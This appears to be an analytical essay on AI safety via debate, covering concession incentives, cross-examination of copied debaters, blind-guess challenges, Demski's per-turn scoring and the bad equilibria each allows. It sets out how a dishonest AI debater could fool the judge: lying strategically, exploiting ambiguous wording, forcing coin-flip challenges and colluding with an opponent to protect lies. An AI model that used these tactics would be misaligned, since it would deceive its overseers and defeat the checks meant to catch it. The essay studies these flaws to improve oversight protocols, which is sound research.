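How much a debater loses by conceding an objection depends on how much the objection matters. Suppose there is only one objection, and let v be Alice's chance of winning the debate if she concedes it and q her chance of winning the new round if she challenges it. The new round decides the debate, so she should challenge if q is greater than v and concede if it is smaller. This is the same as the earlier threshold. With R = L = 1, a chance v of winning is worth 2v − 1, so the effective penalty for conceding is C = 1 − 2v, and the threshold (1 − C)/2 equals v.

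When Bob raises several objections, Alice can improve her chance of winning by conceding one. Suppose she would win a round on one objection 95 percent of the time and on another 70 percent of the time. If she challenges both, Bob, who gets to choose because he is the dishonest debater, picks the one she wins only 70 percent of the time. If she concedes that one, the next round has to be about the other, and her chance rises to 95 percent. The concession does her almost no harm because the judge's verdict is supposed to be about the final round.

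Bob can do the same when he is losing. If Alice has raised one objection that defeats his case and another that is only arguable, he can concede the first and have the debate decided on the second. Under these rules, Alice is better off raising only her strongest objection.

### What a judge should conclude from a concession

A concession shows what a debater expects the judge to decide, which may differ from what is true. In the earlier example with C = 0.5, when both debaters maximized their expected reward, Bob conceded on his 40 weak lies and Alice conceded against his 20 strong ones. A judge who took every concession as proof that the other debater was right would be correct in only 40 of those 60 debates.

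Single objections are harder to interpret. When a debate ends before the round limit because the debaters have conceded every objection, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted any given conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it, and that no other claim has an obvious objection they would probably have accepted.

They are "pretty sure" that this is wrong. If Bob, the dishonest debater, has a 10 percent chance of winning, he should raise any objection with a better than 10 percent chance of succeeding, such as a false one that would convince the judge 15 percent of the time. If Alice challenges it, the whole debate depends on it, and her chance of winning falls from 90 to 85 percent. She should therefore challenge it only if conceding the point would leave her with less than an 85 percent chance.

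Suppose the objection is minor, and the honest debater would still have an 88 percent chance of winning if she conceded it. She then concedes it, even though she knows it is false and would probably have defeated it. The judge assumes that the objection had a better than even chance of success, when the real figure was 15 percent. Refusing to agree to anything false would lower her chance of winning by three percentage points, so the rules here reward the honest debater for a small dishonesty. They also undermine the instruction to treat whatever both debaters agree on as true.

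A better instruction is hard to write because how much the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which in turn depends on how much the judge will infer. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and leave it unsolved.

Two opposite readings can both be right, as we can see by adding more invented numbers to the example. Suppose half of Bob's objections are valid, and Alice would win 30 percent of challenges to valid objections and 85 percent of challenges to false ones.

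If the judge takes a concession as proof that the objection is valid, conceding lowers Alice's chance of winning to 78 percent. She still concedes valid objections, because challenging them would give her only a 30 percent chance. She challenges false ones, because that gives her an 85 percent chance. The judge's reading is therefore correct, since she concedes only valid objections.

If the judge doesn't treat a concession as evidence about whether the objection is valid, conceding gives the debater an 88 percent chance of winning. That is better than her chance if she challenges either a valid or an invalid objection, so she concedes them all. Half of the conceded objections are valid, the same share as before she conceded, so the judge is again correct not to treat a concession as evidence.

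Both are equilibria because Alice can't gain by behaving differently and the judge has no reason to change their interpretation. The first is more useful, since it lets the judge learn something without using a round. Telling the judge to treat concessions as admissions could help bring it about, even if they aren't admissions when training starts.

That works only for objections that matter enough. If an objection is so minor that Alice would still win 89 percent of the time even if the judge fully believed it, she will concede it whether it is valid or not. No instruction can then make her concession show whether the objection is valid, and the judge can safely infer only that she didn't expect to gain by disputing it.

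## What goes wrong if a challenge can be won by guessing?

Instead of conceding, a losing debater can look for a step whose outcome depends on luck. Barnes and colleagues accidentally created such a step with a rule meant to stop dishonest debaters from hiding behind ambiguous words.

### The iceberg with two meanings

An iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The water level stays the same when the iceberg melts, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. In one of the team's physics debates, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

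This debater, Bob, argues first that the iceberg's displacement increases, and second that the increase makes the water spill over. Whether each step holds depends on what "the iceberg" means.

| "The iceberg" means | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| the ice alone | yes | no |
| the ice and the air inside it | no | yes |

Bob needs a yes in both columns, and neither meaning gives him both. But if Alice attacks the first step, he can say he meant the ice alone, and if she attacks the second, he can say he meant the ice and the air.

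Alice can try to explain the switch to the judge, but she has only 250 characters, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably. The judge can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters inevitably say ambiguous things too. Asking Bob what he meant works if one word has two meanings, but not if clearing up every doubtful term would take more text than the judge can read. Even "the displacement due to the iceberg" might refer to the ice below the waterline or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and the fluid it displaces could be air as well as water.

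### How cross-examination pins Bob down

In cross-examination, Alice questions a copy of Bob taken from the moment he made the claim. The copy doesn't know which step she has attacked since, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time until Alice quotes an answer.

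She asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, she attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says both, she attacks the claim that the displacement increases, since the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy won't answer, she can rephrase the question and then show the judge that Bob is being evasive.

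The debate about prime numbers depended on the same device. Bob's claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10" is true if the range includes 5. Under cross-examination he had to say whether it did, and he said it didn't, which left 7 as the only prime.

Alice may ask perhaps ten fresh copies of Bob the same question and choose which answers to show the judge. If Bob's copies are evenly split between the two meanings, all ten will agree only 0.2 percent of the time, so she can almost always show a contradiction. But Bob can use the same rule to look for badly worded answers from an honest Alice. If she words an answer badly 2 percent of the time, ten copies of her will produce at least one bad answer 18 percent of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would make it harder to present a slip as a lie.

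In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle much harder problems. Suppose Bob makes a false claim about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps. He gives the computation's state at the start, halfway through and at the end. Alice challenges the half that contains a mistake, and Bob gives the state at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this until, after n rounds, only a single step remains, which the judge can check.

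Without cross-examination, debate fails if each state of the computation is too long to write down, because Bob can give vague descriptions and decide later what they meant. With cross-examination, Alice can ask copies of Bob from the start of the debate for any single digit of any state, so he can't change his account later. This expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE (problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem) to NEXP (problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time).

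The argument assumes that Alice can predict what Bob's copies will say, because the debaters are copies of the same model. A commenter on the writeup doubted this, since two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each know only their own puzzle. One reply was that the debaters could share the model's internal activity as well as its weights, like one model consulted twice.

### The version for teams of two

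Researchers can't copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for experiments with human debaters. In one, called backtracking, the debaters return to the round Alice asked about if Bob's answer surprises her. Bob commits to the answer, and they replay the debate from there. This could take exponentially long, and it requires good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back.

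The other substitute gives each debater a partner.

1. The partners leave the room while Alice and Bob debate. Alice and Bob can add notes about what they mean, which both of them see but the judge doesn't.
2. In round 5, Alice asks Bob about something he said in round 2. She suspects that he has fitted his answer to what happened in between, and challenges it.
3. Bob's partner reads the debate and notes up to round 2 and answers the same question.
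4. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and notes so far, sees both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner.
5. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate.

Suppose Alice has attacked the step from displacement to spilling, and Bob now says he meant the ice and the air. His partner, who hasn't seen the attack, says he meant only the ice. Alice's partner can see which answer helps Bob and guesses that he gave it. If Bob often adjusts his answers like this, her partner should guess right much more than half the time.

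An honest debater who uses a word in two senses should be safe, since the partner sees the context. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they published it and expected it to have problems.

### Winning half the time with no evidence

The rule doesn't specify what happens if the guess is wrong. A commenter on the writeup pointed out that even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a dishonest team should still challenge as soon as it thinks its chance of convincing the judge has fallen below 50 percent, because a blind guess wins half the time.

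Suppose Bob is losing and challenges an answer that Alice gave in good faith. Her partner gives the same answer in slightly different words. Bob's partner can't tell the two answers apart and guesses, which gives Bob a 50 percent chance of winning the challenge. Alice can't lower that chance by being more honest or more careful, and the judge can't affect the result. Bob can therefore have the debate decided by a coin flip whenever he chooses.

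Let w be Bob's chance of winning if he argues to the end, and let g be his partner's chance of guessing correctly. If a wrong guess loses the debate, a challenge gives Bob a chance of g, so he should challenge when w is below g. If a wrong guess costs nothing and the debate continues, his chance is

g + (1 − g)w.

This is higher than w unless Bob was already certain to win, so he should always challenge. With a blind guess, g is 0.5, so his chance of winning becomes the larger of w and 0.5 if a wrong guess makes him lose, and 0.5 + 0.5w if a wrong guess has no penalty.

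The 100 invented lies used earlier to test concessions show how much this matters. The example again assumes that Bob discovers early how well a lie is working and can challenge once per debate.

| Rule | Bob wins with a weak lie (40 debates) | Middling lie (40 debates) | Strong lie (20 debates) | Overall accuracy of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenges | 10% | 30% | 80% | 68% |
| A wrong guess loses | 50% | 50% | 80% | 44% |
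| A wrong guess costs nothing | 55% | 65% | 90% | 34% |

Under both rules, verdicts are less accurate than coin flips, because Bob gambles on a challenge when his lie is weak and lets the judge decide when it is strong. If he could repeat a challenge with no penalty for losing, three attempts would raise his chance of winning with a weak lie from 10 to 89 percent.

A coin flip between +1 and −1 averages zero, the same score as a concession that counts as a draw. Bob therefore averages +0.12 from lying whether he can concede for a draw or force a coin flip. But conceding shows the judge which answer is wrong, so 84 percent of the verdicts were correct in the earlier example, compared with 44 percent here.

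If a challenge can be won by guessing, Bob can lie, challenge immediately, and win half the time even if the judge never makes a mistake. An honest debater has to beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time, so the debate fails this requirement however good the judge is. In an experiment, a dishonest win rate of 50 percent could look like evidence that judges can't follow the arguments, even though the debates ended before reaching them.

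The figures of 44 and 34 percent assume that Alice's team doesn't challenge first. If a wrong guess loses and both teams make a blind challenge whenever they are behind, Alice's chance of winning against a strong lie rises from 20 to 50 percent, and half of all verdicts are correct.

Alice can do better than that if Bob really has changed his meaning. If her partner is right, say, 90 percent of the time, she should challenge whenever her chance of winning with the judge is below 90 percent. Bob's blind challenge helps him only if he makes it before she does, so both teams have a reason to hurry, even early in the debate. The incentive is also strong when wrong guesses carry no penalty. If the teams take turns making blind challenges until one succeeds, the team that starts wins two-thirds of the time.

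Bob's chance of winning a baseless challenge may be higher than 50 percent. His partner has to identify who wrote an answer, which is different from detecting a lie, and he has just read several rounds of Alice's writing. If he can tell her style from her partner's 80 percent of the time, a baseless challenge succeeds 80 percent of the time.

### Repeating the test

Another commenter called the blind guess a fatal flaw and wanted a spurious challenge to have only a tiny chance, s, of winning. If a failed challenge loses the debate, Bob gains from a spurious challenge only when w is below s. With s at 5 percent, he wouldn't use one on any of the 100 lies, and accuracy would stay at 68 percent.

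One way to reduce s is to require several correct guesses. Suppose a challenge succeeds only if the partner gets at least eight out of ten independent tests right. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong guesses, 56 have eight or more right, so a blind guesser passes 5.5 percent of the time. A partner with a 90 percent chance of getting each test right passes 93 percent of the time.

| Chance that each guess is right | At least 8 of 10 | At least 9 of 10 | All 10 |
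|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 15% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 93% | 74% | 35% |

The test works well if Bob's changes of meaning are obvious. If they are subtle and Alice's partner is right only 70 percent of the time, most justified challenges fail, and Alice loses the debate when hers does. More tests would help. With 100 tests and a pass mark of 60, a partner who guesses blindly passes about 3 percent of the time, and one who is right 70 percent of the time passes about 99 percent of the time.

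A failed challenge still has to carry a penalty. If Bob can repeat the ten-guess test without one, he has a 49 percent chance of passing at least once by luck in a dozen attempts.

Two people also can't easily provide ten independent tests. Once Bob's partner has answered a question about the iceberg, asking him again mostly tests his memory. The team could ask ten different questions, but Bob may have changed his meaning on only one of them, in which case Alice's partner would have to guess on the other nine. Even if she is certain about that one, she has only a 9 percent chance of getting at least eight of the ten right.

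Recognising someone's style is different because it helps on every question. A partner who recognises it 80 percent of the time passes the eight-out-of-ten test 68 percent of the time, even if the other team has been honest. The longer test, with 100 guesses and a pass mark of 60, would be worse because he would pass it almost every time.

### Asking for a yes or no

The commenter who called the blind guess a fatal flaw also suggested removing it. In that version, Alice asks a yes-no question and names an earlier round. Bob answers, his partner answers from Bob's notes up to that round, and Alice wins outright if their answers differ. A yes or no doesn't reveal anyone's writing style, and two honest people working from the same notes should usually agree.

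Bob and his partner can easily defend themselves by agreeing beforehand to say yes to everything. The first commenter proposed reversing some of the questions at random. One partner might have to say whether the animal in Bob's argument is a dog, and the other whether it is not a dog. If each question has an even chance of being reversed, any plan that ignores the content of the questions produces a contradiction half the time on each question, and avoids one across five questions only 3 percent of the time.

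Reversing questions works only if the players can't tell which version is reversed. It also encourages Alice to choose questions that are easy to reverse, which may not be the ones that would expose Bob. The reply was that always saying yes has its own drawback, because the answers also count in the debate. If Alice suspects this strategy, she can ask a question to which a yes helps her case.

Yes-no questions can miss evasions that an open question would catch. The first commenter compared this with a game in which one player thinks of a word and the other tries to guess it. The player who is supposed to think of a word can cheat by never choosing one and just making sure that some word still fits all the answers. A partner asked to name the word from the player's notes can do so only if the player wrote one down. But if the partner is only asked whether the notes contain a word, both can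 say yes even when there isn't one.

With an open question, someone again has to decide whether two answers are different. "Dog" and "canine" should usually count as the same answer, though the difference could matter in a debate about wolves. Under the original rule, the guesser also made this decision. A string comparison would get it wrong, but if the guesser decides, a challenge can again be won by guessing.

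Bob can also attack the yes-no version by asking obscure questions that honest people might answer differently. The commenter who proposed it had in mind harder versions of the question about a tree falling in a forest. If Alice and her partner would each say yes with probability p, independently of one another, their answers differ with probability

2p(1 − p).

Bob's baseless challenge wins 18 percent of the time at p = 0.9 and 50 percent at p = 0.5, as it did when his partner flipped a coin.

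Allowing "I can't say" would protect Alice, but Bob could use it to avoid committing himself. Barnes and colleagues partly address this problem. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal. If the same applied here, Alice could decline to discuss trees in forests without weakening her case, while Bob would have to give up the claim about displacement that his argument needs. The judge would still have to decide whether a question was relevant.

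### What the partners learn, and who challenges first

If the designers cancel any challenge in which the two answers are the same, Bob can no longer win by having his partner guess between identical answers. He may still want to challenge, though, because his partner gets to read the whole debate.

Say Bob's argument depends on an ambiguous word and he expects Alice to ask about it. His partner doesn't know which meaning Bob needs. If Bob first challenges a harmless answer of Alice's, his partner reads the debate and sees which meaning to give. The challenge fails, but the partners' answers can now match. Telling Bob's partner to disregard everything after round 2 wouldn't help much, since he can't forget what he has read.

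If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, Bob has another reason to challenge early, because a harmless challenge uses up the one Alice could have used to expose him. Giving each team its own challenge prevents this, but Bob's partner still learns too much. Teams of three would solve that problem, since one partner could read the debate and guess while the other stays outside and answers questions. The yes-no version needs no guesser, so a team that has made a challenge still has an uninformed partner when the other side challenges it.

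Bob's partner might not even need to read the debate. Another comment on the writeup noted that a partner who can predict how Alice will attack can work out which meaning Bob will need. The comment proposed asking Bob directly as soon as he seems to be relying on an ambiguity. His answer might force Alice to drop her attack and start again on the other step. That makes the debate longer, but it leaves nothing to guess because there is no second answer to match.

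The designers could also keep the partners and drop the automatic win. The judge would then treat both answers as evidence, as in ordinary cross-examination. If Bob made a baseless challenge, the two answers would agree, and his chance of winning should hardly change. But the judge would need enough context to recognise a real change of meaning, and the designers used a partner who had read the notes partly to spare the judge that work.

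### Debates between copies of an AI

Researchers can make real copies of an AI debater, while the human version of cross-examination only imitates them. They can question ten fresh copies of Bob from round 2, none of which has learned anything from the others or from later rounds. Under the rules by Barnes and colleagues, the judge receives the answers as quotations, so guessing who wrote them cannot end the debate. UK AISI was still discussing protocols similar to cross-examination in 2025.

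A different difficulty arises because Alice and Bob are copies of the same model. Bob wants his own copies to agree on what "the iceberg" means without Alice predicting which meaning they will choose. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, partners lose unless they make the same move, and they can't agree on a move in secret. If a team always plays rock, its opponents foresee this and play paper, but if both partners choose at random, they match only a third of the time.

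Barnes and colleagues think the formal version of cross-examination has no equilibrium for this reason. Training might then keep moving from one way of answering to another, so a dishonest win rate measured at one point could soon be out of date.

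## Can a scoring rule make honest concession the best move?

The penalty for conceding has to be small enough that a beaten debater will concede, and the penalty for lying has to be large enough that nobody lies in the hope of getting away with it. It is hard to do both with a single payoff at the end of a debate. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed scoring every turn separately. A debater who concedes loses no further points, and a debater loses two points whenever the other side refutes what they have just said.

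### A refutation for every bad argument

Demski starts from a hypothesis by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher. Armstrong suggests that if a plan would violate a person's values, there is always some way to explain to that person how it would do so. If so, people could choose safely between an AI's plans, as long as they heard the explanation whenever there was one.

Training a second AI to attack the plans isn't enough, because it would learn to make clever objections to good plans too, and nobody has a list of which objections are sound. Demski therefore assumes that every bad objection also has a convincing refutation, as does every bad reply to that refutation, and so on.

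He assumes that the judge makes mistakes but will correct them once the other AI explains them well enough. For example, when an AI proposes a route for a travelling salesman, the judge might approve any route that the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance.

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is honest. Demski's judge instead assesses each claim on its merits. He accepts that this limits what debate can do, and claims only that debate works for problems in NP, where a good answer, such as a short route, may be hard to find but is quick to check.

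### The score after each turn

The game has four rules:

1. One debater makes a proposal.
2. The debaters take turns replying. The debate may stop at random after any turn, and it also stops when nobody has more to say.
3. After each turn, the judge evaluates the new statement as if nobody were going to refute it.
4. If the statement seems to refute the previous one decisively, the speaker gains one point and the other debater loses two. A speaker who concedes or says something unconvincing scores zero for that turn.

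In Demski's example, someone has found a $100 bill and asks two AIs what to do with it.

| Turn | First AI's total | Second AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI suggests buying a kitten. | 0 | 0 |
| The second AI objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work. The judge is convinced. | −2 | +1 |
| The first AI replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The judge is convinced again. | −1 | −1 |
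| The second AI concedes. | −1 | −1 |

The totals add up to −2 because each refutation the judge accepts gives one debater a point and takes two from the other. If the second AI had conceded at once, both would have finished on zero. If the kitten was a good idea all along, the second AI's objection was bad, but both AIs still lost a point each.

A debater's next move doesn't change the points already lost, so a debater at −1 faces the same choice as one at zero. Another false reply is worth making only if it will gain more points than it loses on average. If there is instead a single verdict at the end, a debater who is sure to lose can lie again without further penalty.

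### Why the penalty is two points

Suppose Alice has made a true statement, and Bob has a false reply that would convince the judge. Let r be the chance that Alice then refutes it. Ignoring later turns, the false reply is worth

1 − 2r

to Bob, and conceding is worth zero. He gains by lying if r is below 50 percent. If Alice would catch him 80 percent of the time, the lie averages −0.6, and if she would catch him 30 percent of the time, it averages +0.4.

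If the penalty were one point, the lie would be worth 1 − r on average. Bob would break even if Alice always caught him, and he would gain if there were any chance of her missing the lie. This is why Demski's rule can't be zero-sum, because the refuted debater has to lose more than the other one gains.

Random stopping weakens the deterrent, because Alice may not get another turn. If the debate stops with probability p after each turn and Alice is certain to refute Bob whenever it continues, his lie is worth

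1 − 2(1 − p).

So even if Alice is certain to refute him, that deters him only if 2(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means p must be below 50 percent. If she is less reliable, p must be even lower.

| Chance of stopping after each turn | Value of a lie Alice is certain to refute, penalty 2 | The same lie, penalty 1 | How often Alice must refute lies to deter them, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0 | more than 50% |
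| 10% | −0.8 | +0.1 | more than 56% |
| 25% | −0.5 | +0.25 | more than 67% |
| 40% | −0.2 | +0.4 | more than 83% |
| 50% | 0 | +0.5 | impossible |

A small p is safer but makes debates longer. When p is 10 percent, a debate in which nobody concedes lasts ten turns on average. If the number of turns were fixed instead, whoever spoke last could lie without any risk.

### How much harder lying has to be

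All this assumes that Alice answers Bob's lies, but doing so can lower her score. A successful refutation gains her one point, but she loses two if Bob then convinces the judge with another false reply. Demski concludes that she should answer only if her refutation is more than twice as likely to succeed as Bob's reply to it. So for the game to push debaters towards honesty, lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. Because debaters can choose their lies, this has to hold even when the easiest lie is compared with the hardest true refutation.

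That condition is a little too strict if Bob replies only when Alice's refutation has convinced the judge. In that case, Alice gains on average whenever Bob's reply would succeed less than half the time. Demski uses this looser condition in the comments below the post and still calls it "a pretty high bar".

Suppose true refutations convince the judge 80 percent of the time and false ones 60 percent. Honesty has a clear advantage, but Alice still shouldn't refute Bob's lies under either version of the condition. Bob shouldn't attack her true statements either, because she would refute him too often. So neither debater challenges the other, and opening with a lie scores zero, the same as opening with the truth.

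A larger penalty doesn't solve this. If a refuted debater lost four points, Bob would stop lying once Alice caught more than a quarter of his lies. But by Demski's reasoning, Alice would then speak up only if she was more than four times as likely to succeed as Bob, so more lies would go unanswered.

Demski hopes that honesty can reinforce itself. If lying is hard enough that debaters rarely try it, Alice has little to fear from refuting a lie, which makes lying riskier still. He admits that dishonesty can reinforce itself too, because if refuting lies is hard, debaters mostly won't try, and then they can lie as much as they like.

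### Kovařík's case for zero-sum scoring

Vojtech Kovařík, whose earlier work with Carey defined the debate error, had argued in another post that debate has to stay zero-sum. In his example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percent but create a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge. Kovařík says the debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

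His figures work if the 5 percent applies only when the judge isn't confused. Suppose Alice starts with an even chance. If she points out the flaw, the judge is confused in 10 percent of debates. She wins 55 percent of the rest, so she wins 49.5 percent of all debates and loses 40.5 percent outright.

| A confused judge means | Alice's average if she keeps quiet | If she points out the flaw |
|---|---|---|
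| a draw, worth 0 to each | 0 | +0.09 |
| a loss, worth −1 to each | 0 | −0.01 |

(If she won 55 percent of all debates, she should speak up under both rules.)

Kovařík argues more generally that when the total reward isn't fixed, debaters have to weigh attacking each other against keeping that total high. He recommends testing any change to the rules by imagining greedy, extremely clever human debaters and asking whether they would have a conflict of interest. Debaters can't jointly gain by deceiving the judge under zero-sum scoring, but under Demski's rule, every refutation the judge accepts lowers their combined score by a point. They therefore score higher together if they protect each other's lies than if they expose them.

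Demski replies that Kovařík's example penalises both sides for an unclear debate, which Demski's rule doesn't do. But he accepts that the general worry is "quite relevant" to his game once the debaters stop being honest. If false refutations are always available, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which either player can gain a point by taking two from the other. Unlike the prisoners in that dilemma, the debaters take turns and can resign to stop their losses.

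When a commenter raised collusion, Demski answered that the commenter was treating training too much like a negotiation between people. An AI trained on the immediate result of each move in a prisoner's dilemma learns to defect, because defecting always scores better on that move. His scoring suits such short-sighted training, since a statement's reward depends only on the judge's reaction to it and on the next statement. This seems a fair answer to deliberate collusion, but it doesn't help with Alice's reluctance to refute Bob, which can arise without any agreement between them.

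He also sees one advantage in giving up zero-sum scoring. If researchers had a tool that could detect when a model was trying to deceive, they could penalise deception by both debaters. In ordinary debate, he argues, this penalty might stall training, because one side is supposed to find a plausible lie. That objection applies when the second debater has to oppose the first. The 2018 game lets both give the same answer, so the penalty needn't stall training there.

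### Why a debater who clings on need not win

Rohin Shah questioned whether the new scoring was needed. His objection about the last word applies here, since a dishonest debater who refuses to concede can run out of false replies and lose. In that case, an honest first speaker always wins, and if both debaters answer at the same time, an honest one wins at least half the time. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium under ordinary scoring too.

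Demski agreed that the equilibrium exists but thought it very weak. Suppose both debaters have the same true answer. If they concede to each other, they draw. If one instead starts a long exchange of false replies, each has a 50 percent chance of getting the last word, which is worth the same as a draw. A debater who tells the truth except when that would mean conceding would then do as well as a fully honest one, and better if opponents sometimes miss a lie.

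Shah answered that some true arguments have no convincing false reply. If that holds for one question in ten, a dishonest debater who never concedes loses every debate on those questions and wins half of the others, or 45 percent overall. Honesty then has an advantage, though a debater who can recognise those questions in advance can concede them and lie on the rest.

Shah then argued that false replies were also a problem for Demski's own rule. The first speaker can open with a lie. The second knows a true refutation but expects the first to answer it with a convincing false rebuttal, so the second concedes. Under zero-sum scoring, the second speaker would at least have tried to refute the lie. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

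Shah argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium in the worst case, where convincing replies never run out.

Demski suspects that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing refutation of anything, but that honest refutations are easier to find. His fallback argument is that training changes a model in small steps, and an honest model that starts to lie slightly more will probably lie badly and lose points. To gain points by lying, it would have to learn to lie well in a single step.

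This argument implies that the new scoring adds little. A dishonest debater runs out of lies under zero-sum scoring too if they are hard to find during training. If they are easy to find, Demski's rule deters honest debaters from answering them, so the lies stand. Demski added a note to the post conceding that he gives little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring, and wrote in the comments that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for the rule to be useful.

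A judge may be able to take advantage of the honest side's larger supply of arguments without changing the payoffs. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) studies debaters who care only about winning. In one example, two economists each give a politician a list of countries that support their side. The politician can announce that countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The length of the name is irrelevant to the policy, but the economist with more countries to choose from is more likely to have one that fits.

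The same trick might work on refutations. Suppose Alice has 20 convincing replies and Bob has five, so both can always reply. If an arbitrary requirement excludes each reply with 90 percent probability, Alice has at least one left 88 percent of the time and Bob 41 percent. The requirement helps only if the truth has more convincing arguments than the falsehood, which Demski's argument also assumes.

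### Two equilibria with the same score

When everything has a convincing refutation, it can be hard to tell a good equilibrium from a bad one. An example is Demski's rule with a 10 percent chance of stopping after each turn.

In the honest equilibrium, Alice opens with the truth and Bob concedes. If he raised a false objection, she would refute it, and his average score would be 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8.

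In another equilibrium, Alice speaks first, says anything, and convincingly refutes every objection, while Bob always concedes. Bob has no reason to object even when Alice lies, because a true objection would also average −0.8 for him. Alice has no reason to change either, since answering an objection gains her a point and Bob then concedes.

In both equilibria, the first debater makes one statement, the second concedes immediately, and the score is 0–0. Researchers who looked only at scores and debate length couldn't tell whether they had trained an honest system or one that defers to whoever speaks first.

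*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. Demski's rule fails this test if false refutations are always available. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds that debaters with realistic computing power must be able to reach the honest equilibrium during training. Demski says he doesn't know how to ensure this.

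Li and colleagues avoid the choice between equilibria by restricting the arguments Alice may use, which makes honesty a dominant strategy on every question, not only on average. The debaters still either win or lose. But their proof treats the judge's answer to the final small question as correct by definition. Demski was trying to solve a different problem, in which a false argument can fool the judge until someone explains the mistake, so their result doesn't fix the problem with his rule.

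Making debaters care about the truth wouldn't necessarily remove the bad equilibria either. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, modelled conversations between people who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. As in Demski's game, the conversation can stop at random and either side can refuse to continue. Each person's payoff is

w × (number of true beliefs at the end) − (number of changes of mind),

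where w is how much they value a true belief. In many versions of the game, both would do better if both used arguments that eliminate false positions quickly, but each has a reason to use less demanding ones. Raising w sometimes led to an equilibrium in which the pair ended up with fewer true beliefs. The payoffs differ from Demski's, and the model has no judge, so it is only a warning about debates that aren't zero-sum.

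### Honest debaters who stop practising

Early in training, neither debater can rely on the other to be honest. A debater who keeps arguing may repeatedly lose two points to false refutations, so resigning at the first opportunity is often sensible, even for a debater who is right. The habit can persist because a debater who always resigns never discovers that the opponent's lies have become easier to refute.

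Reaching the honest equilibrium causes a similar difficulty, because debaters then concede as soon as the rules allow and rarely practise refuting lies. If only one opening statement in 100 is false, 1,000 debates give the second speaker ten chances to refute one. But the threat of refutation is what deters lying. With a 10 percent chance of stopping, Alice has to catch more than 56 percent of Bob's false replies. If she catches fewer, lying becomes his better strategy again.

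Demski acknowledges that early resignations leave less training data for the later parts of the game. He doesn't expect short debates to slow training much, because a first speaker who makes a mistake gives the second a reason to speak up. That holds as long as the second speaker can still refute the mistake and doesn't expect a convincing but false reply.

He suggests that honesty could develop one turn at a time. Opening statements would become honest first, because true refutations of them are relatively easy to find. First replies would follow, then the replies to those. Once the debaters were reliable on questions the judge can check, researchers could freeze a copy to help the judge, and train the next debaters on harder questions.

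It isn't clear how much the later turns contribute in practice. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the improvement in verdicts came from the critic's opening stance, and that further rebuttals made verdicts neither better nor worse. This mildly favors short debates, but under Demski's rule a second speaker who resigns at once doesn't give even that first objection. The experiment measured whether rebuttals help the judge, but a rebuttal could deter lies without ever changing a verdict.

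Researchers could preserve the skill by planting false statements in some debates, or by training on questions with known answers, where the reward can depend on the truth instead of the judge's impression. *ReCrit* (2026) does something similar for models that reconsider their answers to scientific questions. By default, a model gets +1 for correcting a wrong answer, +0.6 for keeping a right one, −1 for abandoning a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong.

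Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's first answer is right with probability c. The model averages 0.7c − 0.1 if it keeps that answer and 1 − 2c if it switches, so it should switch when c is below about 41 percent. This is close to honest concession, but when c is between about 41 and 50 percent, the model still defends an answer it thinks is probably wrong. Raising the reward for keeping a right answer would make the model switch less often. The penalty for keeping a wrong answer is deliberately small because a large one could teach the model to change its answers blindly.

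Planted lies also have a weakness. Researchers think them up, so a debater may learn to refute them without getting better at refuting the lies a trained opponent would choose.

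## Can a dishonest debater win with an argument nobody can check?

Most of the rules so far assume that an honest debater can find the false step in a dishonest argument. Irving and colleagues could assume this in their proofs because they gave both debaters unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that the other side's conclusion is wrong without knowing which step to attack. Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem.

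Elizabeth Barnes ran into this problem while arguing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one pipe would squirt farther, using Bernoulli's principle (pressure falls where a fluid speeds up). When she argued the honest side, she was fairly confident that the Bernoulli argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but only by weighing the two whole cases against each other, and the team didn't expect that to work in fields the judge doesn't understand.

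### Searching for a bad step by halves

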